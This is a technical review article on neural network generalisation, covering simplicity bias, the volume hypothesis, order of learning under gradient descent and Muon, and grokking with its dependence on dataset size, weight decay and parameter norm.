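Here $-\log_2 P(U)$ replaces the rule length in the description-length bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the new bound for image networks trained on 10,000 pictures in two classes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network had an error rate of 2.3%, and the bound was 13.4%. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 32.0% and the bound was 48.5%, barely below the 50% expected from guessing. Both the bound and the actual error rose as they randomised more of the labels.

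Real training doesn't sample at random, and the test of whether random sampling approximates it was small. On the seven-input network, two variants of gradient descent found individual functions about as often as an estimate of random sampling predicted. The match was much worse when the estimate assumed a narrower distribution of weights.

### Weakening the bias

A network that favours simple functions could generalise well for an unrelated reason. To test whether the bias matters, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied its strength in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used ten-layer networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs. Drawing the initial weights of these networks from a wider distribution weakens the bias. Some activation functions can also weaken it. The researchers trained the networks on 64 of the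 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the other 64.

About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with a standard deviation of 8 usually learned more complex ones and made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

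The second kind of network still had a strong bias towards simplicity, with its simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. That wasn't enough to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability of each one falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured something close to this at a standard deviation of 1. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total probability of a level rises about a thousandfold with every extra 50 bits of complexity, and nearly all random draws are complex.

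They also tried the classical remedy of capping complexity, discarding every function above a chosen limit. The error rate of the learner that picked at random rose steadily as they raised the limit above the target's complexity. The error rate of the strongly biased networks hardly changed, because those networks rarely reached the complex functions even without a limit.

A wider starting distribution also changes how training proceeds, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the change in bias caused it. Better evidence is that Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of trained networks without modelling gradient descent. They multiplied the probability that a random network has a given complexity by an estimate of how likely functions of that complexity are to fit the data. The result was close to what training produced for three targets and several sizes of training set.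 Image networks were too large for this calculation, but wider initial weights also reduced accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Random solutions and trained ones

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among parameter settings with low training error, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't, so the biases of gradient descent are secondary. Later tests gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until the network fitted the training set, and the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes with methods from molecular simulation, and in many of their models the typical solution generalised as well as the trained one or better.

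The first study used at most 32 training examples and the second used far more. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tests sizes in between, using networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Drawing such networks at random until one fits 600 labels would take far too long, so the paper uses the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, which moves between weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It tends to reject moves towards combinations it already estimates to be common, so it visits rare ones often enough to estimate how rare they are.

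The table gives test accuracy in per cent for their basic network. The "random" column shows the most common accuracy among settings that fit every training label. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes. Guessing scores 10% on both datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random | Full-batch gradient descent | Small-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
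| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Random solutions are far better than guessing, so much of the accuracy comes from the network's structure rather than from gradient descent. But with 30 examples, gradient descent roughly doubles the accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that its advantage generally shrinks as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier studies. In percentage points, the advantage shrinks in all twelve of their comparisons between 30 and 300 examples, but between 300 and 600 it grows slightly in four of them, including small-batch training on Fashion-MNIST in the table. Part of the shrinkage occurs only because both scores approach 100%. On MNIST, random solutions make 1.7 times as many mistakes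 as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio falls on Fashion-MNIST, and with small batches on either dataset. The reconciliation is therefore plausible, but the experiments used at most 600 examples and weights of ±1, which is far from ordinary training.

They also object to the hypothesis itself, calling volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, which the training set doesn't determine. Under one set of test labels, the verb rule "add *-ed*" generalises and the function that adds *-oo* to unlisted verbs doesn't. Under another set the reverse is true, yet the volume of each function is the same. Saying that good solutions take up the most space therefore comes close to restating that networks generalise. Simplicity can be a better explanation because, once someone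 has fixed a measure, it depends only on the function. The large volume of good solutions then follows from two separate claims: that networks favour simple functions, and that the problems people care about have fairly simple answers. This seems logically right to me, but it makes much of the explanation depend on the choice of measure.

### What gradient descent learns first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave the best-known early evidence about the order of learning in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones and tracked the networks through training. Accuracy on clean held-out pictures peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Over the same period, a growing share of pictures lay so close to a boundary between classes that an invisibly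 small change to the pixels could change the network's answer, which the researchers took as a sign that the learned function was getting more complex. They also found that dropout could slow memorisation of random labels considerably with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Image generators show a similar delay before they start to copy their training images.

A small linear model shows why shared patterns come first. Suppose there are 100 training examples and the model predicts $u + v_i$ for example $i$, where $u$ is the weight on a feature that all the examples share and $v_i$ is the weight on a feature that only example $i$ has. If every target is 1, the model can fit the data by memorising ($u = 0$ and every $v_i = 1$) or with a rule ($u = 1$ and every $v_i = 0$). A new example has the shared feature but no trained weight of its own, so the memorising solution predicts 0 for it and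 the rule predicts 1.

Let $r_i = y_i - u - v_i$ be the remaining error on example $i$, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{200}\sum_i r_i^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent is

$$u \leftarrow u + 0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} r_i \qquad\qquad v_i \leftarrow v_i + 0.001\, r_i$$

All 100 examples push $u$ the same way, while only one pushes each $v_i$, so starting from zero, $u$ moves 100 times as fast as each $v_i$. Training ends with $u \approx 0.99$ and every $v_i \approx 0.01$. The memorising solution also has zero loss, but gradient descent never gets near it.

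Now change one of the 100 targets to −1. The table shows the predictions as training goes on.

| Steps | Ordinary examples (target 1) | The exception (target −1) | A new example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 700 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.97 |

After 50 steps the model has learned the rule and applies it to the exception as well. Memorising the exception takes thousands more steps, because only the exception's own weight can do that without making the other predictions worse. The prediction for new examples stays at 0.97 throughout. If the targets are instead randomly assigned, half 1 and half −1, the examples' updates to $u$ cancel, and the model has to fit each example through its individual weight, which learns slowly.

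*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the same explanation for larger networks: a solution that applies to many examples gets more frequent and more consistent updates. It cites the "neural race reduction" of Saxe and Sodhani, in which the fastest-learning route through a network comes to dominate the others. But the linear model exaggerates the difference in speed. It learns random labels about 100 times more slowly than a shared pattern, while the image networks in the random-label experiment took only a few times as long as usual.

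*Spectral bias*, the tendency to fit slow variations in a function before rapid ones, has a similar cause. In a simple example, the inputs lie in a row, and correcting the prediction at one input by 1 unit also moves the predictions at its two neighbours by 0.4 each. When the model corrects all the errors at once, each prediction moves by $1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8$ units if the errors have the same sign (a low frequency), but by only $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$ if they alternate in sign (the highest frequency). The alternating pattern therefore takes about nine times as long to learn.

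With more than one layer, learning can also happen in distinct stages. Suppose the model has to match a pattern of strength $s$ with the product $w = ab$ of two weights, one in each layer, that start out small and equal. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth is slow until both are reasonably large:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s - w)$$

Suppose one pattern has strength 10, another has strength 1, and both products start at 0.001. By time 0.92 the first product is almost exactly 10, while the second is only 0.006 and doesn't reach 0.5, half its final value, until time 3.45. While the second is still small, the loss then barely changes, and the network computes a simpler function than it eventually will.

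People seem to learn in a similar order. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees by three yes-or-no features, and trained small networks on the same task. They measured *sensitivity*, the number of features that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Sensitivity rose during training in both people and networks, because both started with a rule based on one feature and later learned the cases that rule got wrong.

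### Changing the optimiser

If the order of learning matters, an optimiser that changes the order should change the solution. Muon, a recent optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, changes the order by design. An update to a matrix of weights consists of several directions, each with its own strength. Gradient descent moves furthest along the strongest direction, whereas Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that, in two-layer linear networks, a simplified Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed. It is fast because it skips the long waits, but it also skips the stages at which the network has learned only the strongest patterns.

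A translation task tested the consequences. Seven input channels each had their own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels had to produce the vector for that number. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 channel pairings and fitted them perfectly with both optimisers. With stochastic gradient descent, it also gave the right outputs for the other 35, because it had learned a common internal code for the numbers. With the simplified Muon, it had memorised the 14 pairings separately and failed on most of the rest.

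In a second task, a small Transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The version trained with stochastic gradient descent could then count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but the version trained with the full Muon could not. These results are hard to explain by volume alone, because each comparison used the same network and data, and therefore had the same set of good solutions, and differed only in the route training took to them.

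Learning the strongest pattern first doesn't always help. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit more than Muon did, but when the pixel was bright enough to be the strongest pattern, Muon did better. All of these tasks are tiny, and engineers don't yet know how to train large models stably with plain stochastic gradient descent, so it isn't clear how much generalisation large models lose by using Muon.

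### How long the starting point matters

The volume account describes networks with random parameters, and training may erase any bias they start with. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the initial weights of a nine-layer image network by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained each version on CIFAR-10. With stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

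Other training methods removed most of the effect. The gap between the best and worst scale was 4.3 points with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and 4.0 with Muon. With a standard well-tuned recipe (a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the pictures), there was no gap and accuracy was 94.2%.

In a model with two weights, the effect of the initial weights can persist throughout training. If the prediction is $abx$, very small gradient steps change $a^2$ and $b^2$ by equal amounts, so $a^2 - b^2$ keeps its initial value however long training lasts. Starting from $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, a model that needs $ab = 1$ ends near $a = 3.02$ and $b = 0.33$. Weight decay shrinks this difference and moves the model towards $a = b$. How far it moves depends on the product of the learning rate, the decay strength and the number of steps. In the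 image network, with batches of 128, the gap was still 17.4 points when this product was about 0.9, and less than 1 point when it was about 4.7.

Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map. Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion. The network used *batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside it to a standard size, so multiplying all the initial weights by a constant hardly changes which function it computes. The multiplication does affect training, because a step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less. The experiment therefore shows that a good training recipe can make the initial scale irrelevant. But it barely varied the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured, so it can't show whether training erases that bias.

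### What counts as simple

The experiments above used several different measures of simplicity:

- *Frequency*: how rapidly the output varies as the input changes.
- *Sensitivity*: how many small changes to an input, such as flipping one bit, change the output.
- *Description length*: how many bits it takes to write the function down, with Lempel-Ziv complexity as a rough substitute.
- *Parameter norm*: how large the weights are. Different settings of the weights can give the same function, so the relevant figure is the smallest norm that produces it.

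Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the measures they compared were correlated across random networks but not interchangeable. The measures differ most clearly on *parity*, the function that returns 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1. The table compares parity with three other functions of seven bits.

| Function | Share of inputs with output 1 | Average sensitivity (out of 7) | Description |
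|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | One line of code |
| Copy the last bit | 1/2 | 1 | One line of code |
| Parity of all seven bits | 1/2 | 7 | One line of code |
| Coin tosses | About 1/2 | About 3.5 | About 128 bits |

Parity is about as simple as copying a bit when measured by description length, but it is the most complex function possible when measured by sensitivity, twice as complex as a table of random outputs. It also has the highest possible frequency.

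Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent, even though the rule is short. Suppose the label is the parity of 10 bits out of 20, and the learner has to find out which 10. There are 184,756 possibilities, so 18 bits are enough to specify the right one. By the description-length bound, an 18-bit rule that fits 300 examples has an error rate of at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. But on random inputs, the parity of any wrong set of bits matches the label exactly half the time, even if nine of the ten bits are right, so there is no simpler, partly accurate rule for gradient descent to learn first. This helps to explain why the Transformer that Shaw and colleagues trained on a description-length objective never learned the parity rule.

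The difficulty also depends on the type of network. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) trained Transformers and plain layered networks on parities of this kind. The plain networks improved steadily with more examples. The Transformers were less affected by wrong labels but had trouble with long parities. When the number of training steps was fixed, more distinct examples sometimes lowered the Transformers' final accuracy because they learned more slowly. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

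## When does a network replace memorised answers with a rule?

In the linear model with one exception, gradient descent learned the shared rule first and memorised the exception much later. On small arithmetic tasks, networks can learn in the opposite order. They memorise every training answer within a few hundred steps, fail on new questions for thousands more steps, and then start getting those right too. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2021 and called it *grokking*. It is a good test case because researchers know the rule and can watch a network switch to it.

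### From a table of sums to a rule

The standard task is addition modulo a prime number such as 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 past a full turn. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

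Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, examined one randomly chosen training run of a small Transformer. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, but the test loss didn't start to fall until about step 3,500, and the network generalised well only by step 6,000. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports delays of hundreds of thousands of steps in some cases.

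Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what rule such a network ends up with. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every candidate answer $c$. It does this for a few different frequencies $k$ and adds up the scores:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With $k = 1$ alone, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost a tie. With $k = 40$, the same wrong answer scores −0.61, so two frequencies are enough to separate it from the right one. Nanda and colleagues also found that this mechanism grows smoothly, long after training accuracy has reached 100%, so the jump in test accuracy comes at the end of a gradual change.

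### Larger outputs from smaller weights

The cross-entropy loss stays above zero even when training accuracy is perfect. The network gives each of the 113 candidates a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the right answer's logit is 5 higher than each of the others, its probability is 57% and the loss is 0.56. A lead of 10 reduces the loss to 0.005, and a lead of 20 to about 0.0000002. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance.

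Varma and colleagues apply this to a network that contains two mechanisms, or *circuits*. One has memorised the training sums and the other computes the rule. On a training sum, both raise the logit of the right answer, and their contributions add up. If the rule circuit needs less parameter norm to produce the same logits, it is more *efficient*. In that case, strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit by the same amount reduces the penalty while keeping the network equally confident in the training answers. Gradient descent can keep making this change long after the network has fitted the data.

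On this account, three conditions together are enough to produce grokking:

1. The network can fit the training data with a circuit that generalises or with one that doesn't.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

To check this, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which each circuit is a fixed lookup table with an adjustable strength, $w_G$ for the rule and $w_M$ for memorising. On a training input, the right answer gets a logit of $w_G + w_M$. On a test input, the rule's table gives $w_G$ to the right answer and the memorising table gives $w_M$ to a wrong one. The penalty is proportional to

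$$P_G^2\, w_G^{5/3} + P_M^2\, w_M^{5/3}$$

where $P_G$ and $P_M$ set how much norm each table needs. To control the speed of learning, they made each strength the product of two factors. One factor starts at zero, and the smaller the other one is at the start, the more slowly the product grows, as in the two-layer model with $w = ab$. They then removed the efficiency condition and the speed condition in turn.

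| Version | $P_G$ | $P_M$ | Starting factor, rule | Starting factor, memorising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | The rule grows from about step 2,500, and test loss falls late |
| Rule less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal speed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Test loss falls along with training loss |

The first version ends with a mix of the rule and the memorised answers. At the best balance, moving a little strength from one table to the other must leave the penalty unchanged, which requires $P_G^2 w_G^{2/3} = P_M^2 w_M^{2/3}$. With these values, the rule ends up eight times as strong as the memorised answers. If the penalty grew less than proportionally with strength, the more efficient circuit would end up with all the strength. Both tables are written by hand, so the simulation can't show whether real networks meet the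 conditions.

### A threshold in the amount of data

Varma and colleagues explain the efficiency condition by the size of the training set. If a new example follows the rule, the rule circuit already gets it right and doesn't need to change. The memorising circuit has to store the example, so it needs more norm to produce the same logits.

As an invented example, suppose that giving every training answer a lead of 10 requires a squared norm of 600 with the rule, regardless of the number of examples, and 0.4 per example with memorisation.

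| Training examples | Squared norm, memorising | Squared norm, rule | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 600 | Memorising |
| 1,500 | 600 | 600 | Neither |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 600 | Rule |

The two squared norms are equal at $600 / 0.4 = 1{,}500$ examples, the *critical dataset size*. The calculation is the same as for the 200-bit rule that overtakes a table of labels at 280 examples, but with squared norm instead of bits. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the crossover stays at 1,500, provided both norms grow in the same proportion when the network needs larger logits.

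Varma and colleagues measured the two norms separately. They trained networks on random labels to measure the norm for memorisation. To measure it for the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which more than 95% of the output came from the cosine formula. At a given logit size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, but the rule-following ones did not. The random starting weights also made a large difference, and at the extremes some memorising networks were more efficient than rule-following ones.

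The threshold also depends on the network's width. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers of different widths on the same sums. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples for near-perfect test accuracy, while one of width 32 needed about 4,000. A network of width 8 couldn't memorise all 3,000 examples. In some runs it memorised part of them and then learned some of the rule, which raised its training and test accuracy together. The remaining training errors can drive that change, so weight decay doesn't have to.

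### Networks that go back to memorising

If the amount of data decides which circuit is more efficient, taking data away from a network that has already learned the rule should make it memorise again. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, which they call *ungrokking*. To test it, they trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training them on small subsets. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The subsets contained no new sums, so this differs from the forgetting that often happens when a network trains on new material.

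Test accuracy dropped sharply within a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks with modular arithmetic or permutations, and on most of them weight decay again did not affect the subset size at which it began.

They also looked for *semi-grokking*, a late rise to only partial test accuracy, which could happen near the threshold if neither circuit dominates. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended in this state, one of them with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for a while. One run with 1,532 examples stayed near 55% for ten million passes over the data and then rose to 100%. Huang and colleagues also found semi-grokking, over a range of about 1,000 examples below each network's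 threshold.

These results are impressive for a theory of this kind because nobody had reported either behaviour before. But the experiments also show that a single critical size is too simple, and Varma and colleagues themselves call it "an oversimplified concept". Networks that started from the rule ended near 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 for the same accuracy. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't decide the outcome, because the starting point also matters. The networks that started from the rule also reached a lower training loss, so those that started from random weights had not found the best solution available.

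### How long the switch takes

A model with two weights shows where the delay can come from. Suppose it predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the right rule is to copy $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. The training error doesn't depend on $w_2$, so only weight decay can change $w_2$. It multiplies $w_2$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. If $w_2$ starts at 5, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, then $w_2$ takes about 3,900 steps to shrink to 0.1. Until then the model fits its training data perfectly and gets new inputs wrong. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the number of steps, and without weight decay the model never generalises.

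Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves the general linear version of this exactly and finds that the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ when weight decay is weak. The delay followed that pattern closely in an experiment on modular addition. In Kim's theory, the amount of data doesn't affect the rate, but it can change how many directions the training set leaves free and how far the weights have to shrink along them.

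Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, apply the same idea to the norm of the whole network. Let $V_{\text{mem}}$ be the squared norm when the network has memorised the data and $V_{\text{post}}$ the squared norm after it has switched to the rule. If weight decay alone shrinks the weights in between, the squared norm falls by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step, so the delay is

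$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

The theorem gives the delay between memorisation and the switch to a rule up to a constant factor, under assumptions that include a network that behaves almost linearly. In tests on Transformers learning modular addition with seven different moduli, the formula put the moduli in almost the right order, with only 97 and 101 swapped. Its correlation with the delay over all 49 runs was 0.91. Individual predictions can still be far off. For modulus 53, the formula gives about 1,680 steps, and the average delay was 2,086. For modulus 127, it gives about 1,000, and the average was 585. The formula also depends on a norm that can't be measured until the switch is over. A version that uses only information from the moment of memorisation had an average error of 35%.

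The law also requires the norm to fall. On a task where the label was the parity of three input bits, 15 networks learned the training set and the rule at about the same time, and their norms ended higher than they were at memorisation.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the timing more broadly, with 384 combinations of task, width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay. The networks were plain layered ones, and each had up to 150,000 steps. Among the 297 that grokked, the number of steps followed roughly

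$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto \frac{1}{D^{2.04}\;\lambda^{0.64}\;\eta^{0.5}\;H^{0.27}}$$

where $H$ is the width and $D$ the share of all sums in the training set. Doubling the data makes the switch about 4.1 times faster, while doubling the weight decay speeds it up 1.6 times and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

The delay law doesn't explain why data has such a strong effect, since data could change the delay only through the logarithm of the norm ratio. The efficiency account may explain part of it. With the invented numbers above, switching to the rule reduces the squared norm by only 40 (from 640 to 600) with 1,600 examples and by 1,400 with 5,000 examples, so the larger dataset gives a much stronger push towards the rule. But Varma and colleagues say it is unexplained why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset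 shrinks. The speed-up from more data may also have a limit. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) examines this possibility and cites parity tasks where networks learned the rule from a small dataset but failed to learn from a larger one in the time allowed.

Networks do not always memorise the answers before they learn the rule. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) timed memorisation and generalisation separately in Transformers of many sizes. They counted the passes over the data that a network needed to learn modular division, as a measure of generalisation, and the passes it needed to fit random labels with the same total information, as a measure of memorisation. Small networks took longer to memorise than to find the rule, so they generalised without a delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the answers. Larger networks did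 both faster, but memorisation sped up much more, and beyond a certain size it came first.

The network size at which the two times crossed was a good guide to the size at which grokking began. The rank correlation across ten primes was 0.988, although the crossing was typically about 48% above the size at which every run showed a delay. Song and Ye also extrapolated their fitted curves to predict that beyond a prime of about 168, no size of network would grok consistently, because the network would learn the rule first. This was roughly right, as they found five cases of consistent grokking above that limit, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

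### Does weight decay move the threshold?

Varma and colleagues predict that the strength of weight decay doesn't change the critical dataset size, and their ungrokking runs support this. Kataria's results seem to conflict with this prediction. Nearly all networks with a weight decay of 1 or more grokked, but fewer than 60% of those at 0.1 did. Kataria conjectures that the memorised solution is stable when weight decay is below about 1, so that longer training wouldn't help.

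The time limit on the runs is a more likely explanation. By Kataria's formula, cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 makes the switch take 4.4 times as long, and by the simplest form of the delay law it takes ten times as long. A network that needs 20,000 steps at a weight decay of 1 would then need between 88,000 and 200,000 steps at 0.1, but the runs stopped at 150,000 steps. The factor of 4.4 is probably too low, because the formula leaves out the 59 networks that hadn't grokked by the end, and many of those had weak weight decay.

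Other experiments show that a weight decay of 1 is not a general boundary. Truong and colleagues trained ten networks with a weight decay of 0.1, and all ten grokked. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports the same result for ten networks of only about 12,000 parameters learning addition modulo 10. The table shows the full sweep by Truong and colleagues, for addition modulo 97.

| Weight decay | Networks that grokked | Average steps |
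|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | None within 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | None within 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | None |

They attribute the failures at a weight decay of 0.01 to the lack of a gap between the norms before and after the switch. But those networks never switched, so the second norm is only the value at which the runs stopped. By then the squared norm had fallen 19%, from 14,686 to 11,877, while weight decay alone would have reduced it by about 26% over the 15,000 steps. The networks seem to have still been approaching the switch when the runs ended. The trend from stronger weight decay suggests a switch at around 118,000 steps, nearly eight times the length of the runs.

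Kataria's training sets were also large, with at least 2,800 sums for division and 3,800 for addition. Varma and colleagues found their borderline cases at 1,500 to 2,050 examples. If the threshold is similar for Kataria's networks, the rule was the more efficient solution in every run, and weight decay affected only how soon the networks learned it. The two findings would then be compatible, because one is about the solution a network eventually settles on and the other is about the solution it has when training stops. Stopping too early is less of a problem for the ungrokking tests, since those networks started with the slow-to-learn rule and only had to memorise answers. Finite training time is the best explanation available, but it remains untested, because Kataria's networks had a different architecture and none of these studies continued the failed runs until they switched or clearly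 settled.

The other end of the table shows that weight decay can be too strong. At a weight decay of 2, the networks' norm was already near its minimum when they memorised the training data, and at 5 the penalty was too strong for them to fit the data at all. Plain stochastic gradient descent failed even at 1, because the weights shrank to almost nothing before the network had learned any answers. The critical size can therefore be independent of weight decay only within a range where the network can still fit its data.

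### Is parameter norm the right measure?

The most serious problem for the efficiency account is that networks can grok without weight decay, though they usually take longer. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias, which adds to the effect of weight decay. Their account also doesn't cover a failure reported in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), where networks trained without weight decay lost the rule after about ten million steps on an unchanged dataset.

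Other penalties can replace weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking with a small L1 penalty, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights. They also produced it with a penalty on the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the strengths of a weight matrix's separate directions. This penalty favours matrices that use few directions. Grokking depended on there being a solution that both had the favoured property and generalised. In many runs without weight decay, the sum of squared weights grew while the network learned to generalise, so this sum isn't a reliable sign of generalisation.

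A second paper from the group behind the delay law goes further and argues that norm is not the main cause even when weight decay is present. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, look at the *representation*, the list of $d$ numbers that the network computes for each input just before its output layer. If direction $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the variation in these numbers across inputs, the *spectral entropy* is

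$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is 1 when the variation is spread equally over all directions and 0 when it lies along a single one. In ten networks learning addition modulo 97 from 20% of the sums, the entropy dropped an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy rose, and it was close to 0.61 when the networks generalised. The drop fits the cosine rule, which needs only a few directions.

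To test for a causal effect, the researchers kept the entropy high by mixing 10% of another example's representation into each example's own during training. In further runs, they also rescaled the weights throughout training so that their norm matched that of the unchanged networks.

| Condition | Networks that grokked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
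| Mixing, with norm matched to unchanged runs | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The last row shows that the right norm isn't enough to make a network generalise at the usual time. The paper concludes that entropy is the primary driver, but the experiment can't establish that. Mixing makes the network answer each sum from a representation that partly comes from a different sum, which could slow learning for reasons unrelated to entropy. None of the conditions changed the norm alone. Rescaling the weights also seems to have added more than 3,000 steps to the delay from mixing, so interfering with the norm may matter too. And entropy fell in some plain layered networks without any grokking, so low entropy isn't sufficient either.

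The group's two papers also report different changes in the norm. In the entropy experiments, it rose while the networks memorised and then levelled off. In the delay-law experiments, which used the same sums but trained on 50% of them, the squared norm fell to less than a tenth of its earlier value. Under the delay law, grokking requires such a fall, so the law does not seem to apply to the entropy runs. Together with the results for L1 and the nuclear norm, this suggests that squared norm is one of several measures of complexity on which the rule can have an advantage, and that it decides the outcome mainly when weight decay is the strongest pressure on the network.

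It isn't clear how much of this applies outside arithmetic. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that researchers have produced grokking on other kinds of data by starting with much larger weights than usual, and that studies without this step report ordinary generalisation. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation requires two separate groups of circuits, with no circuits in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar and arithmetic at the same time, and they expect its circuits to vary widely in efficiency and speed of development.

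## Why do models that learn from their prompt generalise first and memorise later?

Networks that learn from examples in their prompt often first acquire a general method that works on new tasks. If training goes on long enough, they can lose that method and rely on the tasks they have memorised. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises its training answers first and finds the rule later.

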